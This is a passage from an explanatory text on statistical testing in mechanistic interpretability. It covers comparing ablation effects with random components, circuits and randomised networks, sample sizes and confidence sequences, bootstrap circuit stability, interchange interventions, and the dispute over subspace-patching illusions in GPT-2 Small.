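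The three probabilities also depend on the replacement value, because the ablation's effect does. A head can have a PN of 0.30 when zeros replace its output and 0.05 when its mean does. Resampled values also make an average PN ambiguous, because the result on each prompt then depends on the donor. An average of 0.30 could mean that 30% of the prompts break with every donor, or that every prompt breaks with 30% of the donors. In the first case the head matters for a particular kind of prompt, and in the second for a particular kind of replacement. Reporting the share of donors that break each prompt shows which case holds.

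Finally, a probability calculated as a share of inputs depends on which inputs the researcher chose. Suppose that 30 of the 90 prompts that the intact model gets right follow one sentence pattern and 60 follow another. The ablation breaks 24 of the 30 and 3 of the 60, so PN is 0.80 for the first pattern and 0.05 for the second. The overall PN of 0.30 describes neither pattern, and a test set with equal numbers of each would give 0.425. The separate values are more useful than the average unless the mix of prompts matches one that matters outside the experiment.

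## Testing against chance and reporting uncertainty

The effect of ablating a head is exact for one sentence and one replacement value, but it may not be unusual. If ablating almost any head in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit difference by 0.6, we would learn little about the head in the worked example from the same drop. Researchers therefore need a fair comparison before they call an effect large. They also need to know how much an average effect would change on a new sample of prompts, which requires different methods.

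### Random components

GPT-2 Small has only 143 other heads, so a researcher can ablate each of them on the same prompts. Suppose five of them lower the score by 0.6 or more. Under the null hypothesis that the tested head is no different from the rest, it is equally likely to hold any of the 144 ranks, so the chance of finding it in the top six is 6/144, or about 0.04. This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.

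The calculation is valid only if the researcher chose the head before seeing any effects. In a scan of 144 heads, one always has the largest effect, so its p-value of 1/144 is not evidence that it is relevant. A relevant head can also have a high p-value, because the comparison tests whether a head is *unusually* relevant. If 30 heads contribute to a behaviour, the weakest of them has a p-value of 30/144, or 0.21.

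The comparison heads should also resemble the tested head in other respects, such as depth. Heads in the last few layers write almost directly to the logits, so comparing a late head with all the others partly measures the effect of its depth.

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, compared a selected group of learned features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with both random and matched groups. Patching the selected features from a prompt with a different answer moved the logits towards that answer by 19.4 on average over 20 prompts. Patching equally many random features moved them by 6.8, and patching features matched on estimated influence moved them by only 1.6. The gap between the selected and matched groups is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.003). The matched features had a smaller effect than the random ones, which is odd because matching on influence should give them a larger effect.

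### Random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, apply the same idea to whole circuits, which they treat as sets of connections. They tested six:

- **Compiled (two circuits):** tiny transformers built from known programs, so the researchers know the right circuit.
- **Name completion:** the published circuit in GPT-2 Small.
- **Greater-than:** a GPT-2 Small circuit that completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
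- **Induction:** a circuit in a two-layer model that repeats a sequence from earlier in the text.
- **Docstring:** a circuit in a four-layer model that fills in the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

Some of their tests compare a published circuit with 100 random ones, which they build by adding random paths from input to output until each one reaches a chosen size. One null hypothesis is that the published circuit beats at most 90% of random circuits at reproducing the model's score. To reject it at the 5% level, the published circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100. Another test compares the damage from removing the published circuit with the damage from removing random ones.

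The other tests compare the circuit with an ideal one, which would score higher than the full model about as often as it scores lower. With the ideal circuit removed, the rest of the network would have scores that are statistically independent of the full model's. Every connection in the ideal circuit would also be necessary. To test whether connections are necessary, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this at least 1,000 times to learn how much the score changes when an unnecessary connection is removed.

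| Test | Compiled | Induction | Name completion | Greater-than | Docstring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does as well as the model | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Leaves nothing relevant outside | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Has no unnecessary connections | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |
| More faithful than random circuits (their size as a share of the model) | not reported | pass (30%) | pass (90%) | pass (90%) | pass (30%) |
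| Worse to remove than random circuits from outside it | not reported | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Worse to remove than random circuits from the whole model | not reported | pass | pass | pass | fail |

The docstring result is unclear because it is listed as a pass in the paper's main results but as a fail in an appendix, where fewer than half of the connections are reported to be distinguishable from random ones. The compiled circuits pass the first test by construction, since their output is identical to the model's.

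A pass in the lower three rows is positive evidence, because the researchers had to reject the hypothesis that the circuit is no better than a random one. The strength of that evidence depends on the random circuits used. A small random circuit is easy to beat because it usually lacks some essential path. The name-completion circuit beats random circuits that contain 90% of the model, which is much harder.

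In the upper three rows, the null hypothesis is the ideal, so a circuit passes unless the test rejects that hypothesis. A weak test is therefore easier to pass. In the first test, for example, the null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The name-completion circuit outscored the model on only 24% and clearly failed. But with just ten prompts, the test rejects the null hypothesis only if the circuit outscores the model on at most one or at least nine of them, so a circuit that does so 24% of the time would pass in about 73% of experiments.

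The induction circuit's pass on the second test has this weakness, since it rests on only 40 sequences and a p-value of 0.669. That p-value does not mean there is a 67% probability that nothing relevant remains outside the circuit. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real failure. The usual remedy is to swap the hypotheses, as the MambaVision study did. The null hypothesis becomes "the difference is larger than this margin", so a small sample makes the claim harder to support.

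The first test also counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.001 below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

The failures are still informative, especially about unnecessary connections. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the name-completion circuit, without making either circuit less faithful.

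Shi and colleagues also found that removing the greater-than or name-completion circuit did more damage than removing the *entire* model when the replacement values came from matched prompts, but not when they were zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues saw the same pattern with the name-completion heads. Removing a circuit can therefore do more damage than removing random circuits partly because the remaining parts now push the output towards the wrong answer. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

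### Randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Some regions of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem. They gave 300 film reviews to a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which can't have learned anything about sentiment. Many of its activations still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p below 0.05. A classifier trained on the random activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing, because the activations still carry information about the words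 in each review. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the classifier result.

The researchers' remedy is to run the whole analysis again on networks with the same architecture and random weights. If $B$ is the number of random networks, and $k$ of them give a result at least as strong as the trained network's, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks and $k = 0$, this is 1/21, or 0.048. Twenty are enough because, if the trained network were just another random one, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution.

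With 20 random networks, p is below 0.05 only if none of them does as well as the trained network. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 random networks, up to four can do as well and p stays just below 0.05. Testing many components separately takes far more networks. For 144 heads, holding the overall error rate to 5% requires a p-value of at most 0.05/144 for each head, which takes at least 2,879 random networks. An alternative is to compare the largest effect among the trained network's heads with the largest in each random network, for which 20 are again enough.

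The test changed the conclusions of three probing experiments, each of which used 100 random networks. Sentiment classifiers did better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not significantly outperform the same classifiers on random networks at any layer. Part-of-speech classifiers significantly outperformed their random-network counterparts only at the middle layers. In the third experiment, the researchers predicted the locations of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. They kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, so much of the location information in the model's activations was already present in its input. Predictions from the trained model's final layers were still clearly better than those from the randomised ones.

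These examples use probes, and full randomisation suits ablations less well. A random network can't do the name-completion task, so its clean and corrupted scores will both be near zero. The trained network then beats it too easily on the raw drop, and recovery scores become unstable. The paper calls full randomisation a low bar and lists other options, including partly trained checkpoints and randomising one block at a time. For an ablation, a partly trained network that can do the task a little seems a more informative comparison, although it's unclear how much training is too much.

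### How many prompts an average needs

Beating a comparison doesn't make an effect precise. Suppose a head's average recovery over a sample of sentence pairs is 0.50. Asiaee uses a simple rule, due to Hoeffding, for how many pairs guarantee a given precision:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the half-width of the interval and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the interval misses the true average. The rule requires independent samples and scores between 0 and 1, such as clipped recovery scores. For ±0.05 at 95% confidence, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.05, and the rule gives 3.689/0.005, which rounds up to 738 pairs.

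If the researcher scans all 144 heads, 95% intervals could miss the true value for about seven of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of intervals, so $\delta$ becomes 0.05/144. The requirement rises to 1,732 pairs per head, and all 144 intervals then contain their true values with probability at least 95%. This is only 2.3 times as many pairs as a single head needs when tested alone, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of heads. The full scan still takes about 249,000 patched runs.

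Researchers often want to scan the heads and report only the best one. Its average in the scan tends to be too high, because luck helped it come first. One solution is to choose the head on one set of pairs and measure it on 738 new pairs. The second measurement needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because it tests only one head.

Hoeffding's rule is cautious because it allows for the worst case, in which half of the scores are 0 and half are 1. Even in that case, the usual normal approximation would require about 385 pairs. If the scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, it would require only 16, although the approximation is unreliable for such a small sample.

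Any such interval covers only the distribution that the pairs came from, such as sentences from the 15 templates.

### Checking the results along the way

Researchers often check the results after 100 runs, then after 200, and stop when they look convincing. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this. It has a 5% chance of missing the true value at each check, and the misses don't always coincide, so the chance of at least one miss is higher than 5%. With ten equally spaced checks on the average of normally distributed data, it is about 19%. With unlimited checks, a miss is eventually certain, and a researcher who stops at the first "significant" result selects those misses.

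A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for every sample size, that are all correct simultaneously with probability at least 95%. The researcher can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any time. Asiaee's simpler version divides the permitted error probability $\delta$ among the sample sizes, giving size $n$ a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. This makes the intervals wider. After 738 runs the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and it takes 4,172 runs to reach 0.05.

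Most of that loss comes from Hoeffding's worst case, which a second version avoids. For every possible value $m$ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the scores will fall on a particular side of $m$. Each score $Y$ multiplies the capital by $1 + \lambda(Y - m)$, where $\lambda$ is a bet chosen beforehand. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval therefore excludes every $m$ whose gambler has reached 20.

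The gamblers' wealth grows quickly when scores are consistent. If every score is 0.97, a gambler who bets against 0.90 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the largest bet Asiaee allows, gains 3.5% per run and reaches a wealth of 20 after 88 runs.

Asiaee tested both versions on the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small by restoring groups of 3 to 13 heads from the clean run. The table gives the number of runs needed to show that the average recovery is at least 0.90 or 0.95.

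| Heads restored | Average recovery | Runs for 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs for 0.90, betting | Runs for 0.95, betting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 runs, the interval half-widths were about 0.070 with Hoeffding's method and 0.005 with the betting method, so the choice of method determines whether the experiment is practical. The three heads that recover so much are the name movers, whose clean outputs already include the results of earlier heads.

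The choice of interval method also matters when comparing two explanations. In a small image classifier, Asiaee compared two ways of simplifying a layer on the same inputs and found a difference of −0.033. The Hoeffding interval had a half-width of 0.067, so the difference could be zero, but the betting interval had a half-width of 0.016, which rules out zero.

To check that the intervals work, Asiaee repeated an experiment 500 times for each setting and counted how often the interval contained the true value when the experiment stopped. The paper summarises the results for betting as 0.930 to 1.000. The 0.930 comes from intervals with a 90% target, so it meets that target. At the 95% target, the lowest value was 0.966, for a researcher who looks after every ten runs and stops as soon as the interval excludes a chosen value. The check used the image classifier, so it supports the mathematics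 but doesn't directly test the GPT-2 experiment.

Asiaee's method also covers researchers who deliberately look for failures. If they test more of the interventions that have failed so far, a plain average will make the explanation look worse than it is. Asiaee corrects this bias by weighting each result by its intended probability divided by the probability actually used. The targeted search didn't reduce the number of runs needed, however. Showing that a poor explanation was poor took a median of 118 runs, against 88 with ordinary random sampling, and showing that a good one was good took 3,800, against 1,217. Each median comes from only five repetitions, so the smaller gap may be noise.

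### How much circuits change with the data

Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) measured how much a connection's exact effect varies between prompts in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean. For a popular approximation that estimates effects from gradients, it was often larger than the mean.

We can estimate a single connection's average effect precisely even when the effect varies a lot between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5% of the mean. Collecting more prompts reduces the standard error, which measures how well we know the average, but not the standard deviation, which measures how much the effect depends on the prompt.

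A search builds a circuit from thousands of averages, and a small error in one can move a connection near the cut-off in or out of the circuit. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 possible connections. To measure how much circuits vary as a result, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement (the bootstrap), and searched for a circuit in each. They compared pairs of circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in either. The average overlap across three models and three tasks was 0.561. For comparison, two circuits of 25 connections each that share 18 have an overlap of 18/32, or about 0.56.

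The overlap varies widely around the average. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, every resampled dataset gave the same circuit. On name completion, the overlap was 0.67 in the same model and 0.39 in Llama-3.2-1B. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight reported combinations of model and task, only GPT-2 Small on subject–verb agreement reaches it.

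New datasets gave a higher overlap of 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. The researchers take this as a sign that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. But a new dataset also contains sampling error, so at equal size its circuits should vary about as much as those from resampled data. Circuit quality also differed sharply. On name completion in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit's answer differed from the model's on 66% of prompts with resampled data and 15% with new data. The conditions may have differed in more than the choice of prompts, so it is safer to treat the 0.561 overlap as a warning that a new sample could change the circuit than as a measure of how much it would.

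### Selection frequencies

If a search picks a connection in 84% of resampled datasets, it is tempting to call this an 84% probability that the connection matters. It is really the probability that the estimated effect clears the cut-off. Consider a connection with a true average effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts:

| Prompts in each dataset | Selected with a cut-off of 0.09 | Selected with a cut-off of 0.11 |
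| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 84% | 16% |
| 100 | 98% | 2% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

The connection is equally relevant in every cell. With enough data, the frequency becomes 0% or 100%, depending on the cut-off the researcher chose.

The meaning of a selection frequency also depends on what varied between the searches. In *CIRCUS*, only the pruning thresholds vary, while the data and the network stay fixed. Parekh computes one graph of estimated effects for a prompt, prunes it with several combinations of thresholds, and records the share of combinations in which each connection survives. A frequency of 1 means that the connection survives whichever of those combinations the analyst picks. Parekh states that the frequency isn't a posterior probability (a degree of belief after seeing the data) and gives no guarantee about the rate of false discoveries.

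Even this modest reading requires choosing the combinations carefully. If each one is stricter than the last, the connections that survive all of them are the same ones that survive the strictest, so the other combinations add nothing. This happened on all 50 Gemma prompts when Parekh used three combinations of that kind. With nine combinations that were strict in different ways, the connections that survived all nine matched those that survived a single combination on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

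Connections kept under all 25 threshold combinations had about 70 times the estimated influence of those kept under only one. This result is nearly circular, because the thresholds remove connections with little estimated influence. Ablation is a better test. The rank correlation between the number of combinations that kept a connection and the size of its ablation effect was only 0.29, so frequent selection is weak evidence of a large effect.

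*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) varies the data instead. It deletes each example at random, usually with a probability of 0.6, runs the search on the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component found in more than 95% of the searches goes into the circuit, and one found in fewer than 5% stays out. The method makes no decision about the rest.

This procedure guarantees that a component with a frequency above 0.95 will still appear in most searches if one image in the dataset is replaced. The new image is present in only 40% of the searches, so it can change the component's frequency by at most 0.40, which leaves it above 0.55. The decision about the component can still change, although the theorem is worded as if it could not. A component whose frequency fell from 0.96 to 0.60 would be undecided on the edited data.

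With these settings, the guarantee covers one added, removed or replaced example. Covering more edits requires deleting more examples in each search. Anani and colleagues report guarantees for up to 59 edits, but the formula then requires deleting about 99% of the examples, which only a large dataset can support. The guarantee is about the search's stability, so a component that the search always picks for a bad reason will also pass.

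In GPT-2 Small, the stable circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits with 58% fewer connections on name completion and 75% fewer on the greater-than task. The researchers tuned the deletion rate and threshold for each language task and reported the best combination, so part of the reduction may come from the tuning.

### A bootstrap interval that shrinks without new data

A more direct use of resampling is to put an interval around each connection's average effect. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) did this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, their entry to a competition on finding circuits, to keep only connections whose effect has a consistent sign. In GPT-2 Small, 9.1% of connections had positive estimated effects in some samples of name-completion prompts and negative ones in others.

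They drew $\tau = 10$ bootstrap datasets, computed a connection's average effect in each, and took the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the ten averages. Their 95% interval is

$$\mu \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

The division by $\sqrt{\tau}$ is a mistake. Each bootstrap average already covers a full-sized dataset, so the spread $\sigma$ between the averages estimates the standard error. Dividing $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{\tau}$ measures how precisely ten resamples estimate the mean of all possible resamples. Drawing more resamples can make that estimate as precise as anyone likes without adding any information about the connection.

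Suppose the average effect over 100 prompts is 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. The standard error is 0.10/√100 = 0.010, and $\sigma$ will be close to that.

| Bootstrap datasets | Correct half-width | Half-width with the extra division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | about 0.020 | 0.0062 |
| 100 | about 0.020 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | about 0.020 | 0.0006 |

The correct interval runs from about −0.010 to 0.030, so the sign of the effect is uncertain. With the extra division, ten resamples are enough to put the whole interval above zero, and 1,000 make the estimate look almost exact, even though the data are the same 100 prompts throughout. With ten resamples, a supposed 95% interval would contain the true average less than half the time.

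The mistake doesn't invalidate the competition results, because Nikankin and colleagues judged the filter by the circuits it produced. The filter raised their measure of circuit performance in GPT-2 Small from 2.93 to 3.19 on the validation data, and it may work well as a rule of thumb for discarding unstable connections. But the "95%" has no meaning, and the filter discards fewer connections as the number of resamples grows. The correct interval is $\mu \pm 1.96\,\sigma$, or the range that contains the middle 95% of the bootstrap averages. More resamples make the ends of that range more stable, but narrowing it requires more prompts.

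## From relevance to an account of what the component does

Testing more sentence pairs can make the interval around a head's recovery of 0.5 arbitrarily narrow, but it can't show what the head does. The head could be copying "Mary", pushing "John" down, or only passing on the position of the repeated name, and all three fit the same recovery. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation a component is supposed to perform, so that they can work out where an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

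The predictions for this head are easy to write down. The third experiment below replaces the head's output in the clean run with its output on "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Anna gave a drink to", where the repeated name is again the second one.

| Experiment | Copies the right name | Pushes the repeated name down | Passes on the position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate the head | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
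| Restore the head and read the two logits separately | "Mary" rises | "John" falls | Either or both change |
| Write in the Tom-and-Anna output | "Mary" falls, "Tom" rises | "John" rises, "Anna" falls | Nothing changes |
| Restore the head but hold everything later at its corrupted output | Score still rises | Score still rises | Score doesn't change |

The ablation doesn't distinguish between the accounts, but the Tom-and-Anna patch gives a different result for each. The third account is a real possibility in this circuit, because Wang and colleagues found that the four heads steering the name movers away from the repeated name mainly pass on that name's position. A head can also do two of these things at once, which would give mixed results.

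Hu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to how several parts work together, with an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in a motor area on both sides of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might hold a copy, or each might depend on the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disturbed but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Together, the two experiments suggest that the sides are partly redundant and that either can restore the other, which neither experiment would have shown alone.

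### What a claim about mechanism assumes

The effect of a patch is a matter of calculation, so it needs few assumptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that an experiment can determine a component's indirect effect uniquely and still leave open whether the mechanism is located there. The extra assumptions come in at that second step. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching:

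- **Circuit completeness:** the components under study include every pathway that produces the behaviour.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is dormant in normal runs.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the score captures the property that the claim is about.

Not every claim needs all three. "This head copies names" can be true even if other heads also copy names, so it doesn't need completeness. Completeness is necessary for the claim "These 26 heads are the circuit", and the backup heads in GPT-2 Small show how completeness can fail. Exclusivity matters for both claims, because a patch that activates a dormant pathway gives little evidence about how the model normally works.

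Lin and Liu want papers to follow a convention from econometrics. Authors would state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. They would then number their assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. Lin and Liu answer the objection that this is premature by saying that they aren't imposing any particular causal framework. They also address the worry that authors would fill in the section mechanically, saying that reviewers should look for real assumptions and for results that would count against those assumptions.

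Their evidence that papers neglect these assumptions comes mainly from an audit of ten papers, which they chose by hand to cover several methods. One person coded the papers and searched their main text. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, six discussed the assumptions in part, and four didn't state them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed. The missing sections are weak evidence, since a paper can discuss its assumptions under another heading. The four papers that didn't state any assumptions are stronger evidence, although a hand-picked sample of ten can't show how common the problem is.

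A second audit covered 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. But the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, method, venue and year, so they could not have found such a section even if the full paper had one. They also judged that 19 of the 30 papers used a score in place of an assumption under a strict rule, or 26 under a looser one, but an abstract has little room to state assumptions. When judging whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders agreed on only 57% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

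Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to be stronger than the evidence. This figure depends on how the annotators interpreted ordinary verbs. They could read "This head encodes the position" as a claim about the mechanism, or just as a common way of reporting that a patch worked.

### Circuits that pass the same test

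An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which several explanations fit one result. The example is the OR network again, with A and B each copying an input X that is 0 or 1. A researcher proposes a circuit, sets every component outside it to 0, and compares the circuit's outputs with the full network's.

| Proposed circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
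| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In ordinary runs, three of the four circuits reproduce the network perfectly. Choosing the smallest leaves "A only" and "B only" tied, and a general preference for simplicity can't break the tie because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged. The last two columns break it. If the circuit is A only, setting B to 1 should do nothing, but in the full network it changes the output to 1. Only the circuit with both components is consistent with all the results.

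The paper proves that adding interventions can only remove explanations from the set that fits perfectly. A researcher who had run only the ordinary test should report that either pathway is enough, not that A is the circuit. It is hard to know which interventions to add. In a large network, two pathways may be redundant only in some contexts, and nobody has a general method for finding the experiment that separates them.

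### Interchange interventions

Setting A to 1 while X is 0 gives A the value it takes on the other input. Researchers call this an interchange intervention when they use it to test a proposed algorithm. The procedure is the same as in activation patching, except that the researcher first writes down the algorithm, matches each variable to some activations, and works out the answer each patch should produce.

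An algorithm for the name-completion task could have one intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name, and output the name in the other position. Take these two prompts:

- **Base:** "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The repeated name is second, so the answer is "Mary".
- **Source:** "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". The repeated name is first, so the answer is "Tom".

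If the researcher copies the position from the source into the base run, the algorithm outputs the second name in the base sentence, "John". The network should also output "John" if the patched activations carry the position, but "Tom" if they carry the answer itself. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

This test is more informative than an ablation because many kinds of damage can lower a score, but few would produce the particular wrong answer that the researcher predicted. With only two names in the sentence, though, a damaged model might output "John" quite often by chance. The test should therefore include sentence pairs in which the repeated name is in the same position in both sentences, so the patch should leave the answer unchanged.

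In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used this test to trace the position through GPT-2 Small. At each location they used distributed alignment search, which learns the direction in activation space whose patches best match the algorithm. At the last token, accuracy was about 11% for the residual stream entering layer 8 (counting from 0), 48% for that layer's attention output, and 69% for the stream leaving the layer. The attention heads in layer 8 therefore seem to add much of the position information, which agrees with the published circuit.

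When Wu and colleagues searched each head in layer 8 separately, every head had an accuracy of 0%. They conclude that the information is spread over several heads. But accuracy counts only changed answers, so a head that supplied a third of the signal could still score 0%.

### Many algorithms in one small network

A perfect score on this test doesn't show that no other algorithm fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

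Starting from circuits, they ran every subnetwork alone and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. The average circuit had about 536 readings consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543 across all 85.

One experiment started from two algorithms for computing XOR. The first checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. The second checks whether the first input is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The experiment found both algorithms in the same network with perfect interchange accuracy, in 159 different placements.

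These counts need some care because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, and some of the 85 circuits may differ by only a neuron or a connection. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, and that is little evidence for telling one gate from another. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, up to about four gates, so a more demanding behaviour can reduce the number of possible explanations.

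By contrast, enlarging the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of explanations found by the circuit search from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The final layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why. That seems fair, although these counts shouldn't be applied to language models.

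Interchange accuracy also means less when the search for matching activations is very flexible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of this kind can in general find explanations even for networks with random weights. Tests against randomised networks offer some protection against this problem. The paper also notes that researchers often report interchange accuracy without an interval, even though they estimate it from a sample of prompt pairs.

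### The dispute over subspace patching

Searching for a direction brings its own problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda show that patching a direction can change the answer in exactly the expected way even if the network doesn't use that direction. Their toy network has one input $x$, three hidden values and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

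The signal travels through $h_3$. $h_1$ changes with the input but is disconnected from the output. $h_2$ is dormant, so it could change the output but is always 0. If we run the network on 1 and patch from a run on 5, along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Patching $h_3$ would have given the same output. The patch along the mixed direction works because the two runs differ in $h_1$, and the patch turns that difference into a change in $h_2$.

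MLPs have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP's 3,072 neurons feed an output of 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction representing the position of the repeated name, first in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and then in the residual stream after that layer. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name usually gets the higher logit.

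| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole MLP or residual stream | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "connected" means the part that can affect where the name movers attend. Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, which Makelov and colleagues take as the sign of an illusion. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't depend on what the MLP learned.

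They consider another explanation, in which the MLP contains two directions that both carry the position but cancel each other, and the patch changes one and upsets the balance. They can't rule this out, but think such exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. Their analysis also suggests that almost any MLP between two communicating components will contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of those MLPs took part in the task.

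Wu and colleagues object that the test also rejects good explanations. By its standard, $h_3$ is an illusion too, even though it plainly carries the signal in the toy network. Only part of that direction is connected to the output, and they calculate that patching this part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

This objection depends on a detail of scaling. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and the connected part of $h_3$ is shorter than that:

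| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | $h_3$ | Equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole direction | 5 | 5 |
| Connected part, original length | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Connected part, rescaled to length 1 | 5 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to strengthen their objection, but in the toy network it removes the difference. After rescaling, the test also no longer flags the supposed illusion. The network has a single output, and only one direction in the hidden layer is connected to it, so patching that direction always transfers the whole signal. This makes the network too small to show whether the test is fair. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between its directions artificial, because rotating the hidden layer gives the mixed direction the role of $h_3$. An MLP with 768 outputs doesn't have the scaling problem.

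Their objection about the size of the effect is more serious. Patching the MLP direction changed the answer on only 4.2% of prompts, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find anything. They add that a fall in the logit difference can look large when nothing important has changed. For example, the logit difference halves if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the clean logit difference in this task averages about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is a drop of roughly 1.6, which is not trivial. Makelov and colleagues argue that three components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

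Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from one pair of facts and used it to make a model give the wrong city for a landmark. A direction fitted to a single pair needs to work only on that pair, so it may not represent anything general. This is a good criticism, and it is also a reason not to trust a learned direction just because its patch works.

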